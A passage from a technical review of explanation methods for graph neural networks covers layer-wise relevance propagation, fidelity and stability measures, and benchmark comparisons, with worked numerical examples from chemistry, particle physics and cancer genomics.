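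Another way to study a trained model is to change the jet and observe the output directly. In *Dissecting flavor tagging with graph neural networks*, Budhraja, Singh and Singh (2026) trained ParticleNet to distinguish quark jets from gluon jets. Gluon jets tend to be broader and contain more particles. To separate the two effects, they stretched or compressed jets while keeping the number of particles fixed. The network's output moved towards "gluon" for broader jets, especially when the number of particles was low or intermediate. This shows that the network responds to width itself, not only to the number of particles. Because the classification task was different, the result does not confirm the finding about top quarks, but a similar experiment could test it.

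Correlations are weaker evidence of what a network uses. Patel and Ganguly (2026), in *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging*, used three methods from other families, including GNNExplainer, and found that the methods' node scores correlate with established measures of jet structure. A network could produce such correlations by using those measures or something else that varies with them.

### Flaws in the models

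The sentiment network of Schnake and colleagues classified a sarcastic sentence as positive. The highest-scoring walks covered short phrases such as "more entertained" but not the wider combination of words that made the sentence sarcastic. This is a reasonable account of the mistake, but the method could hardly have produced a different one, because a walk in a two-layer network visits at most three words. No walk score could represent a longer combination, even if the network had responded to it.

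In another sentence, the name "Hugh Grant" counted as evidence of positive sentiment and "Sandra Bullock" as evidence of negative sentiment. Schnake and colleagues averaged the walk scores over the whole dataset to search for more examples. The three most positive single words were "solidly", "wonderfully" and "lewis". This search found a suspicious name without anyone having to read thousands of explanations, but the average for a rare word may depend on only a few sentences.

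The node-flipping tests support GNN-LRP's scores for this network in general, but they do not test the effect of any particular name. Replacing "Hugh Grant" with another actor's name and comparing the predictions would test that directly.

Researchers already knew of a flaw in the image classifier VGG-16, which recognises dumbbells partly by the arms that hold them. Schnake and colleagues used walks to find where in the network this happens. For one photograph, the third and fourth blocks detected the arm and the dumbbell separately. In the fifth block, walks from both converged on a point near the wrist, which suggests that this block combines them into a single concept. The earlier discovery supports the claim that the network uses the arm, but the claim about the fifth block depends on the walk scores for one image.

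### A flaw that test accuracy missed

The clearest independent evidence of a flaw comes from simulations by Esders and colleagues, who trained five versions of PaiNN on a 42-atom peptide. Each version had a different number of layers and a different cutoff (the greatest distance at which two atoms exchange messages directly), chosen so that the layers together always covered 15 ångströms. They ran 30 simulations with each version and counted how many became unstable.

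| Layers | Cutoff (ångströms) | Average energy error (kcal/mol) | Unstable simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.10 | 22 of 30 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.13 | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.09 | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.22 | 4 of 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.33 | 11 of 30 |

All five errors are well below 1 kcal/mol, the usual standard for chemical accuracy. The one-layer network failed most often even though it had the second-lowest test error. Esders and colleagues report that the unstable simulations came from the networks whose interactions departed furthest from known physics.

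This is a real test, because whether a simulation fails does not depend on the scores. But it covers only five networks, and the researchers gave some of them extreme settings that they expected to cause problems. It would be more useful to know whether the scores can predict which networks will fail when all have ordinary settings.

Certain forces between distant atoms should weaken as a fixed power of the distance. Esders and colleagues also found that the interaction strengths in the networks did not follow this expected curve, and the problem was not limited to the extreme networks. The comparison is approximate because these strengths are shares of relevance, not forces. The researchers still suggest changing the architecture to represent this decay better.

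Bonneau and colleagues found a smaller flaw in one of their methane networks. PaiNN gave some groups of three molecules a stabilising score even though two of them were close enough that repulsion should have dominated. SO3Net did not do this. The training data contained very few such arrangements, which probably explains the error. Repulsion between pairs was about ten times stronger, so the simulations still looked normal. The scores may therefore have revealed the problem before it caused a failure, but nobody has shown that it would.

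### New hypotheses

None of these research groups used relevance scores to form a new hypothesis and then confirmed it in an experiment. The closest examples concern cancer genes.

*Explaining decisions of graph convolutional neural networks* (Chereda, Bleckmann and colleagues, 2021) uses gene activity data from 969 breast cancer patients. In 393 of them, the cancer had spread to distant parts of the body within five years. The graph has 6,888 genes as nodes, with edges between genes whose proteins interact. Every patient has the same graph but different activity values.

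They trained the network on 872 patients and explained its predictions for the other 97 with a positive-only version of LRP. For each patient, they selected the 140 genes with the highest scores and drew the connections between them to find out which genes might be driving that patient's cancer.

Some results agreed with existing knowledge. Chereda and colleagues illustrated the subnetworks of two patients with the luminal A subtype, and both included the gene for the oestrogen receptor, which tumours of this subtype typically carry. Other results suggested possible leads for treatment. For one luminal A patient whose cancer had spread early, the method selected the genes FOS and PTPN11, and a database linked both to existing drugs. Chereda and colleagues say that the subnetworks have not yet been validated experimentally.

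They also checked the method on a simpler problem, training a network to recognise whether blood vessel cells had received TNF-alpha, a protein that causes inflammation. This network was about 96% accurate, compared with 76% for the cancer network. They explained eight test samples, and in five of them the selected genes overlapped significantly with the group of genes that another research team had linked most strongly to the treatment. This shows that the method can find relevant genes when the signal is strong.

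There are two reasons to be cautious about the cancer subnetworks:

- Many of the selected genes do not distinguish the two groups of patients. One gene, EEF1A1, appeared for all 97 patients. Another, VIM, appeared for 79% of patients whose cancer had not spread and 77% of those whose cancer had. One possible reason is that the positive-only rule can favour genes that are highly active in everyone.
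- The network may not need the correct protein interactions. Chereda and colleagues report that shuffling the genes' positions in the graph did not reduce accuracy on a standardised version of the data. They suggest that this is because the network's filters reach seven steps, while fewer than six separate any two proteins.

The shuffling result affects how to interpret the connected subnetworks, which Chereda and colleagues contrast with the mostly isolated genes that another method, SHAP, selected. A graph convolution passes relevance to neighbouring genes whether or not their connection is biologically important, so the selected genes can form a connected group even if the model would predict equally well with different connections.

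Simulated data can reveal some of these problems before researchers interpret real results. In a study of plants and pollinators, Anakok and colleagues simulated networks with known environmental effects on the connections and checked whether explanation methods, mainly gradient methods, could recover those effects. They then applied the methods to about 500,000 interactions recorded by a French citizen science project. The results suggested a possible effect of land use, but correcting for differences in how people collected the data changed some of the estimates.

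Follow-up experiments are also scarce for other families of explanation methods. *A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning*, a 2026 study of antibiotic resistance, used GNNExplainer to select genes that may help a bacterium survive treatment. It checked these genes against other models and biological databases, and proposed them as candidates for future experiments.

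EMOGI, a GCN that predicts cancer genes from protein interactions and data on mutations and gene activity, has the strongest experimental support, though for its predictions rather than its explanations. According to the review *AI approaches for the discovery and validation of drug targets*, LRP helped to identify groups of newly predicted genes, some of which the network had classified mainly because of their interactions. ecancer's *165 new cancer genes identified with the help of machine learning* reports that cell culture experiments showed that tumour cells need the predicted genes to survive.

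Those experiments support the network's list of genes, but they do not test the explanations for its predictions, and a correct prediction can have an incorrect explanation. One could test whether an explanation accurately describes the network by removing a gene's interactions from the graph and checking whether EMOGI still classifies it as a cancer gene. Testing the explanation as a biological hypothesis would require disrupting the same interactions in living cells.

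## How is an explanation tested against the model it explains?

The most common kind of test alters the input according to the explanation and runs the same network again. For example, a test might delete a gene's interactions and check whether EMOGI's prediction changes. Other tests check the size or consistency of an explanation, or compare it with a pattern that researchers planted in the data. A poor explanation can do well on any of these tests.

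### Fidelity by removal and by retention

Most methods score every edge or node, so a tester first selects the highest-scoring ones and treats them as the explanation, E. Let p(G) be the probability that the network assigns to its predicted class for the graph G. The two standard measures are

Fidelity+ = average of [ p(G) − p(G without E) ]

Fidelity− = average of [ p(G) − p(E alone) ]

A high Fidelity+ means the prediction depends on E, and a low Fidelity− means E is enough to produce it. In the three-node example, we can calculate both using the output score instead of a probability. If E is the edge 1–2, removing it lowers the output from 5 to 0, so Fidelity+ is 5. Keeping it and removing edge 2–3 lowers the output from 5 to 4, so Fidelity− is 1. For edge 2–3, Fidelity+ is 1 and Fidelity− is 5, so it is the worse explanation on both measures.

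The measures can also conflict. Suppose a molecule contains two NO₂ groups and the network needs only one of them to predict that the molecule is mutagenic. An explanation containing just one group has an excellent Fidelity− but a Fidelity+ near zero, because the network can still make the prediction from the other group when the first is removed. If the network needs both groups, the same explanation has a high Fidelity+ but a poor Fidelity−. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a "characterization score", the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so if both measures are 0.9, the two numbers are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is only 0.18.

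Neither Fidelity+ nor Fidelity− penalises a large explanation. The whole graph has a perfect Fidelity− of 0, and removing it leaves the network with no input. A fidelity score therefore means little unless we also know the explanation's size.

### Sparsity and stability

The usual measure of an explanation's size is the fraction of the graph it selects. Rathee, Funke and colleagues (2022) call this fraction sparsity in *BAGEL*, so a lower value means a smaller explanation. Pope and colleagues instead counted the nodes left out, so in their results a higher value means a smaller explanation. A good value on either scale shows only that the explanation is small, since a single randomly chosen edge would also score very well.

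Stability usually means that a small change to the input causes only a small change in the explanation. One can measure it as the distance between the explanation scores for a graph G and those for a slightly altered graph G′. High stability is reassuring if the network processes both graphs in the same way. But a small change can switch a ReLU on or off, and then a faithful explanation should change too. A method that gave every edge the same score would be perfectly stable but would not show which edges matter. Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) also warn in *Zorro* that such measures need not agree.

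In *Measuring What Matters*, their 2026 benchmark, Nerini and colleagues use the word differently. They run a method twice on the same input and compute

stability = 1 − ‖a − b‖ / 2

where a and b are the two lists of scores, each rescaled to length 1. LRP and the gradient methods score 1.00 because they involve no randomness. The benchmark's guidelines describe 0 as the value for completely random explanations, but two lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.65. GraphMask, which learns which messages a network can do without, scored 0.86 for edges in node classification. That is less impressive than it looks.

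### Why removal creates unfamiliar graphs

A network learns from complete graphs, and its accuracy on similar graphs is weak evidence of how it will handle a fragment. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of MUTAG, where the expected explanation for a mutagenic molecule is an NO₂ group. This group has two edges and is much smaller than any molecule in the training data. If the network gives the fragment a low probability, the explanation may be wrong, or the network may respond unpredictably to tiny graphs. Fidelity+ has the same problem, because a large drop may mean that the removed part was important or that the remaining graph is unlike any in the training data.

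"Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks" proposes measures that change the graph less than the original ones do. Robust Fidelity+ removes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁. Robust Fidelity− keeps the whole explanation and keeps each other edge with probability α₂. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the original measures, while α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 leaves the graph intact, so both measures are 0 for any explanation. The paper's experiments use α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9 and average over 50 random samples.

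To test the measures, Zheng and colleagues made progressively worse explanations from the planted motif by deleting up to 90% of its edges and adding up to 90% of the other edges. They calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the number of edges by which the explanation differed from the motif. A correct measure should give worse scores as this number grows, so the correlation should be −1 for Fidelity+ and 1 for Fidelity−.

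| Model and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2motif | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
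| GIN, BA-2motif | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The original Fidelity+ has the wrong sign in four of the eight cases, which casts doubt on many published comparisons that rely on it. The robust versions are almost perfect in seven cases. In the remaining case, both versions rank the explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on that dataset. The GIN may instead not use the planted motif at all, in which case the measures could be right and the "gold standard" wrong.

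The robust measures work less well for small explanations. When an explanation has two edges and α₁ = 0.1, 81% of the samples remove nothing, so the score averages many zeros with a few real effects. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the whole graph still gets the best possible score.

RDT-fidelity, which both *Zorro* and *BAGEL* use, fills the unselected features with random values instead of deleting them, and averages the result over many fillings. This avoids treating zero as "absent", but random values can be just as unlike the network's training data. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) instead fine-tunes the network on graphs with edges removed, so that such graphs are no longer outside its training data. However, the fine-tuned network is not the one that needed explaining, and it may have learned to use whatever evidence remained. The paper also includes two useful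 reference points, a "truth" explanation that marks exactly the planted edges and an "inverse" one that marks all the others.

### A measure that notices irrelevant edges

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that most of these measures follow one template. Each changes the graph in a set of ways and averages some measure of how much the output changes. Changing the unselected part tests whether the explanation is sufficient, and changing the selected part tests whether it is necessary. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the choice of changes can move a score across its full range. Two studies may therefore report conflicting "faithfulness" results without either being wrong.

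The practical effect was smaller in the paper's own example, which compared three networks that select a subgraph before making a prediction. One network, LECI, scored 81 against 78 for another, GSAT, when the test could swap in the unselected part of a different graph. When the test only deleted edges, LECI scored 82 and GSAT 84. These differences are about as large as the variation between the five training runs.

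They also prove that adding irrelevant edges to an explanation doesn't change its score on Fidelity+ or the robust version. Suppose only one edge in an explanation matters. Fidelity+ removes the whole explanation, so it always removes that edge. Robust Fidelity+ removes that edge 10% of the time, whether the explanation contains four edges or forty.

Azzolin and colleagues delete a fixed number of edges, b, from the explanation. With b = 2, the edge that matters disappears half the time from an explanation of four edges but only 5% of the time from one of forty. b must not scale with the explanation's size, because the edge would then be equally likely to disappear from both. It shouldn't depend on the size of the individual graph either. If b were 10% of the graph's edges, a two-edge explanation would lose one edge in a graph of 10 edges and both in a graph of 20. They therefore base b on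 the average graph size in the dataset.

One test compared the two measures on GSAT's explanations, keeping either the top 30% or the top 90% of edges. Robust Fidelity+ scored these 18 and 21 respectively, slightly favouring the one with 90% of edges. The fixed-budget measure scored them 54 and 34. It could still reward an explanation that contains one important edge and misses the rest, so it should be paired with a test of sufficiency.

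### When the model ignores the planted motif

An explanation can also be tested without altering the graph, by comparing it with a known answer. Researchers plant a motif that determines the label, train a network, and use AUC to measure how well the explanation identifies the motif's edges. This assumes that the network uses the motif. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argue that it often does not, and that a faithful explanation then gets a low score.

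In BA-2motif, for example, every graph contains either a house or a ring. A network could detect only the ring and classify every other graph as containing a house. In a graph with a house, the house would then be the planted answer but play no part in the prediction. Part of the motif may also be enough for a correct prediction. Himmelhuber and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found that a square or a triangle from the house led a network to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house. An explanation that marks only the triangle would lose points for omitting edges that the prediction may not depend on.

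High accuracy does not rule this out. *B-XAIC Dataset* includes a task in which a network must recognise substructures that tend to cause misleading results in drug screening. The network achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of at least 0.92. Yet for some molecules, the Shapley values of its own output ranked the atoms almost in reverse, with an AUC of 0.10 against the correct substructure. These Shapley values are calculated by deleting atoms, so part of the mismatch may reflect the network's response to unfamiliar fragments.

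Planted answers can also be too easy to find. Zitnik Lab's *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, which presents the GraphXAI benchmark, notes that choosing random nodes or edges can recover the answer in some datasets. Tortorella (2025) argues that generated datasets therefore make explanation methods look better than they are, and that datasets with realistic graphs are so scarce that chance strongly affects comparisons.

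Faber and colleagues responded with three benchmarks, named infection, community and saturation in their code. They aimed to choose tasks that a network can hardly solve accurately without using the intended evidence. In the infection task, for instance, a node's distance from the nearest infected node depends only on the path between them. In a saturated network, the evidence is so strong that a small change to it no longer affects the output, which is a known problem for gradient methods.

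He, Mishne and colleagues reused two tests from an earlier paper, the infection task, on which they compared algorithms for finding the best walk, and a test of negative evidence. In the second test, a graph of 2,000 nodes contains 10 red and 10 blue nodes, and a one-layer network predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The edge gradients were correctly positive for neighbours of the predicted colour, negative for neighbours of the other colour and close to zero for the rest. GNNExplainer scored edges to neighbours of the opposing colour near zero, the same as irrelevant edges. Because the network is linear and has one layer, LRP-0, gradient times input and occlusion all give the same scores. The test can therefore reveal this flaw in a mask-learning method, but it cannot show any advantage of decomposition over gradients.

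### Gradient times input against LRP

The largest recent comparison that includes a decomposition method is *Measuring What Matters*, published in July 2026. It doesn't use planted answers. For each prediction, the test makes changes in the order that an explanation recommends until the prediction flips, up to a limit of 100. The number of changes is called the effective compactness, K. Pertinence is then

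pertinence = (number of steps k ≤ K at which C(k) < C_random(k)) / K

where C(k) is the model's output after k changes and C_random(k) is the output after k changes in a random order. The score is an average over many random orders. For edges, each change is a removal. For features, the test copies in a value from a typical example of another class, which should produce less unnatural inputs than zeros would.

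Nerini and colleagues explained 100 predictions for each combination of task and dataset. Their models were two-layer GCNs and graph attention networks. The following results are for node classification on Cora, BA-Shapes and a network of software developers on GitHub. Saliency is a gradient that isn't multiplied by the input.

| Method | Feature pertinence | Edge pertinence | Feature changes needed | Edge removals needed |
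|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 35.9 | 43.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

Gradient times input also needed fewer changes than LRP in the other three types of task, for both features and edges. Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient times input as the default method and suggest a minimum pertinence of 0.6. LRP falls below that minimum for features in edge regression (0.55) and for edges in edge classification (0.58).

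The result counts against an unidentified variant of LRP or the way it handles attention, not against decomposition in general, because LRP-0 equals gradient times input in a ReLU GCN. The benchmark cites Bach and colleagues for LRP, but their paper contains several rules and the benchmark does not specify which one it uses. Its code is proprietary, and the table averages over both architectures. The final step of the edge-level networks may also matter, because most of them multiply the features of the two nodes together, and LRP needs an extra convention to divide relevance between the factors of a product. The gap in feature pertinence is 0.27 for edge classification and 0.07 for node classification.

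The feature test is also rather coarse. For each feature, it keeps only the largest of the neighbours' scores, then changes that feature in every neighbour at once, so it doesn't reward a method for identifying which neighbour mattered.

### Networks with known reasoning

If researchers set a network's weights by hand, they know what it uses without relying on training to find the intended rule. Monti, Bajardi and colleagues did this for node features in *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers* (2024) and found that explanation methods often react unexpectedly to easily overlooked technical details.

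Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, extended this approach to edges and included LRP. In their two-layer network, some nodes start with a label, and in each layer every node adopts the most common label among its neighbours. An edge counts as important if it belongs to a minimal set of edges whose removal changes the prediction, where minimal means that removing only part of the set would not change it. This definition handles redundant evidence well, because an edge can be important even if removing it alone has no effect.

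The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over 100 predictions per dataset, on a scale from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of selected edges that are truly important, and it matters here because so few edges are important. If a method finds all 10 important edges among 1,000 but also selects 20 others, its false positive rate is only 2%, but its precision is 33%.

| Dataset | LRP | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | Deconvolution |
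|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 99.4 | **99.5** | 99.1 | 91.3 |
| PubMed | 98.9 | 98.8 | **99.1** | 95.3 |
| OGBN-ArXiv | **97.5** | 92.1 | 95.3 | 65.7 |

All three datasets are citation networks. LRP matches the best methods on the two sparse ones and outperforms them on the larger, denser one, but the comparison omits gradient times input. The network is also much simpler than a trained one.

In many of the errors, a method gave a negative score to the edge from a neighbour and a positive score to an edge leading into that neighbour. This is probably because two negative contributions multiply to a positive one when a distant node weakens the support for a neighbour's vote and that vote counts against the prediction. But each vote in this network has a fixed size, so weakening its support has no effect unless the vote changes. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson therefore lower the score of any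 edge whose message continues along an unimportant edge. This raised LRP to 100 on Cora and PubMed and to 99.2 on OGBN-ArXiv.

LRP did worse than integrated gradients on dense random graphs, where each node has about 50 neighbours, because many of LRP's scores were almost zero. Multiplying the network's weights by a number below 1 fixed most of the problem without changing any classification. The likely cause is the sigmoid at the end of the network, whose slope is nearly zero for large inputs (about two billionths at an input of 20). Explaining the value before the sigmoid should avoid this.

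In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 networks by hand, each of which detects a particular chemical pattern in real molecules. The networks made no errors on millions of molecules. Each has two versions that always give the same answer but combine the atoms' features differently to reach it. Integrated gradients ranked every atom of the pattern above every other atom, in every molecule tested, for 11 of the 14 patterns with one version and for only one pattern with the other. Gradient times input did so for one pattern with one version and for none with the other.

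Explanation quality can therefore depend on how a network computes an answer, even when the answer is the same. Gradient methods still did much better on average than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which were mostly no better than chance. WOMBAT does not test LRP or any other decomposition method. Applying one would require a rule for products, because each message in these networks is a product of three numbers.

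### Older comparisons and the missing tests of walks

Earlier studies disagree about which family of methods is best. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, found that gradient methods worked better for node classification, while perturbation methods agreed better with the expected answer for graph classification. Simple saliency maps often beat more sophisticated methods in GraphFramEx, a 2022 benchmark, according to He, Mishne and colleagues' review of earlier work. But saliency did poorly in *Measuring What Matters*, so its performance depends on the test.

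The evidence for decomposition is mixed. Gradient times input beat an unspecified form of LRP on trained networks, while LRP matched or beat integrated gradients on hand-built networks. DEGREE beat a simple gradient at finding planted motifs, but Faber and colleagues' objection applies to that test. GNN-LRP beat gradient times input at node flipping, which also produces graphs unlike the training data.

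None of the newer benchmarks tests walk scores. *Measuring What Matters* excludes GNN-LRP, and Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson leave it out of their edge comparison, noting that it needs a separate implementation for each model. The main evidence from comparing walk scores with known paths still comes from the infection experiments, where the networks were trained and may not have followed the true route.

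The majority-vote network would allow a stricter test. In this network, both edges of a two-step path are provably important whenever the path starts at a node with the predicted label and passes through a neighbour that adopts the same label. The correct explanation of each prediction is therefore a known list of walks, and one could check whether GNN-LRP ranks these walks above the rest.

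## Why can scores that add up correctly still mislead?

Scores that add up exactly to the output describe how the network reached its answer only if they also divide the output in the right way, depend on what the network learned, and help predict what the network does when the input changes. The total can be correct even when any of these conditions fails.

### The total does not identify the right rule

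Bach and colleagues define layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, and they note that algorithms that satisfy these constraints can give different results. They suggest also requiring that the larger of two positive contributions get at least as much relevance as the smaller, but this still does not determine the exact values.

Even the ranking of the inputs can depend on the rule. For example, in a network without biases, one first-layer neuron receives 6 from node A and −4 from node B through a negative weight, and another receives 3 from node C. Their activations are 2 and 3, and the output is their sum, 5.

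| | Node A | Node B | Node C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −4 | 3 | 5 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 3 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 3 | 5 |
| Drop in output after removing the node's contribution | 2 | −4 | 3 | 1 |

Node A ranks first under LRP-0, ties with node C at γ = 1 and ranks second at γ = 3. Removal also ranks C above A, but it matches LRP-0 on B. Conservation requires the scores to add up to 5, while the three effects of removal add up to 1, so no value of γ can make the scores match all three effects.

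Researchers use different values of γ. Schnake and colleagues used 3 for their sentiment network, but for an image classifier they used 0.5 in the third block and halved it in each later block. In a network without biases, all these settings conserve the output, so researchers can't use conservation to choose between them.

### When large scores cancel

In the three-node example, node 3's first-layer ReLU is closed. If node 3's own feature rises from 1 to above 2, the ReLU opens:

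| Node 3's feature | Output | Score of node 1 | Score of node 2 | Score of node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | 5.99 | 8 | −4 | 1.99 |
| 2.01 | 6.02 | 8 | −6 | 4.02 |

The output barely changes, but node 3's score doubles and node 2 counts much more strongly against the prediction. Node 3's first-layer activation is now 0.01, which LRP-0 splits into −2 for the walk 2→3→2 and 2.01 for the walk 3→3→2. The gamma rule makes no difference because all the weights are equal.

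Pooling the walks by their middle node gives that copy a relevance of 0.01, so a reader might ignore it, even though removing node 2's message to it would raise the output by 2. Effects can also cancel within a single walk, because its score is a sum over neurons. A walk score near zero can mean that nothing important travelled along the walk, or that strong effects cancelled. Adding up the absolute values of the neuron-level scores would distinguish the two cases.

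An attacker can search for small changes like this one, which alter an explanation while keeping the prediction. He, Mishne and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues that found explanations of graph neural networks (GNNs) to be fragile under adversarial attack, and a study by Fang and colleagues of how robust GNN explainers are. A fragile explanation can still be right. In the example, the network did become more sensitive to nodes 2 and 3 when the ReLU opened. But two graphs with almost the same features and output can have very different explanations, so a single explanation is weak evidence about similar cases. The gamma rule should reduce some of these jumps by shrinking negative shares, but that doesn't show how well it resists a deliberate attack.

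### Replacing what the network learned

An explanation of a trained network should change if random numbers replace the trained weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers by randomising the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and comparing each new explanation with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. This network reaches over 95% accuracy on its training data but does no better than chance on new images, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

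Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The result for gradient times input was mixed, which matters here because LRP-0 gives the same scores in ReLU networks. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomised, and the scores still resembled the originals in their ranking by absolute value and on two measures of image structure. But the correlation between the rankings by signed score dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Gui and colleagues argue that gradient times input failed this test, so GNN-LRP may be insensitive to a model's parameters. The mixed result weakens that argument, since the ranking by signed score did change when the weights were randomised.

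The outline remains because a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0, whatever the weights. Word scores in a citation network would have the same problem, since most words are absent from any given document. Node scores for molecules would not if each atom has a single nonzero feature with the value 1, because the atom's score is then the derivative. But a graph's connections could have a similar effect. A well-connected node lies on many walks, so it may get a large share of the relevance even in an untrained network. When GNN-LRP highlights such a node, comparing its score with the one from an untrained network would show how much is due to training. Mokhtar and colleagues made a similar comparison for particle jets, and the pattern in the LRP edge scores almost disappeared in the untrained networks.

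The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on this task.

### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped develop LRP, defend it against these tests in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They agree that explanations should depend on a network's parameters, but argue that a method can fail the tests for other reasons.

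Their first objection is to how the tests measure change. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and partly depends on how their values vary together. Two maps of unrelated random noise get an SSIM close to zero, which counts as an excellent result, so the tests favour noisy methods.

They also argue that randomising the top layers should leave part of a good explanation unchanged. If the lower layers ignore a feature, the layers above can't respond to it, so it should score about zero both before and after randomisation. They show this on VGG-16 using the gamma rule, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01. After they randomised everything above layer 12, the surface of a lake and an area of grass were still irrelevant, and the outline of a fish still stood out.

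Skip connections have a similar effect. In ResNet-34, randomising a layer left many class scores strongly correlated with their original values, so a faithful explanation should not change much either. SchNet also has skip connections, so its explanations should also stay somewhat similar after randomisation.

These arguments are a good reason not to rank methods by this test alone. But they do not establish how much similarity is acceptable, and an explanation that hardly changes is still suspicious. Binder and colleagues also point out that several versions of LRP beat gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients in tests that hide parts of the image. Guided backpropagation beat them too, although it barely responds to random weights. A method can apparently find influential parts of a photograph while using little of what the upper layers learned.

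### How information from later layers disappears

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a mathematical reason for some of these failures. The positive-only rule gives each input to a neuron a nonnegative fraction of the neuron's relevance. Passing relevance down through many layers therefore averages it repeatedly, and the result gradually stops depending on where the relevance started.

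Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 60% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 40% to the second, while the second passes on 30% and 70%. The table shows how a relevance of 1 divides, depending on where it starts:

| Layers passed | Starting at the first neuron | Starting at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.30 and 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.48 and 0.52 | 0.39 and 0.61 |
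| 3 | 0.444 and 0.556 | 0.417 and 0.583 |

The total is 1 throughout, but the difference between the columns shrinks by 70% with every layer. If the two starting neurons represented two classes, their explanations would soon be almost the same.

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long product of nonnegative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose columns are all multiples of each other. To measure the effect in three image classifiers, they started from two random lists of relevances and compared the results using cosine similarity. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method they tested except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. For the positive-only rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in a network with six layers. On VGG-16, that rule produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same picture. The alpha-beta rule with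 α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, so allowing some negative relevance does not always prevent convergence.

Some graph studies use methods that the theorem covers. Chereda and colleagues used a positive-only version of LRP to select cancer genes, and one gene appeared in the results for all 97 patients. Convergence could explain this, but so could high activity of that gene in every patient. Pope and colleagues used excitation backpropagation, which follows the same rule, but many of the nodes it highlighted were specific to one class, so the explanations for their networks of three graph layers kept some information about the class.

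*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues instead that such maps represent the input information that the network used, not a score for each input. If so, they may still help find relevant regions, but adding up their values to compare two regions would make little sense.

### Does the gamma rule lose information too?

The theorem does not cover LRP-gamma, because some of its fractions can be negative, and Sixt and colleagues did not include it in their main experiments. The closest combination they tested used LRP-0 in the final layers of VGG-16 and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Randomising the weights changed these maps mostly by making whole regions stronger or weaker, while the fine detail stayed similar.

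A small calculation shows why γ might matter. Suppose neurons P and Q each have a relevance of 1 and share the same three inputs. The inputs contribute 2, 1 and −2 to P, and 2, −2 and 1 to Q. The negative contributions come from negative weights.

| Rule | Shares from P | Shares from Q | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2, 1, −2 | 2, −2, 1 | 0 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 1, 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.33 |
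| LRP-gamma, γ = 3 | 0.8, 0.4, −0.2 | 0.8, −0.2, 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Positive-only | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 0.80 |

Raising γ shrinks the large opposing scores, which makes the explanation less noisy. It also makes P and Q divide their relevance more similarly, so the explanation depends less on which one was active.

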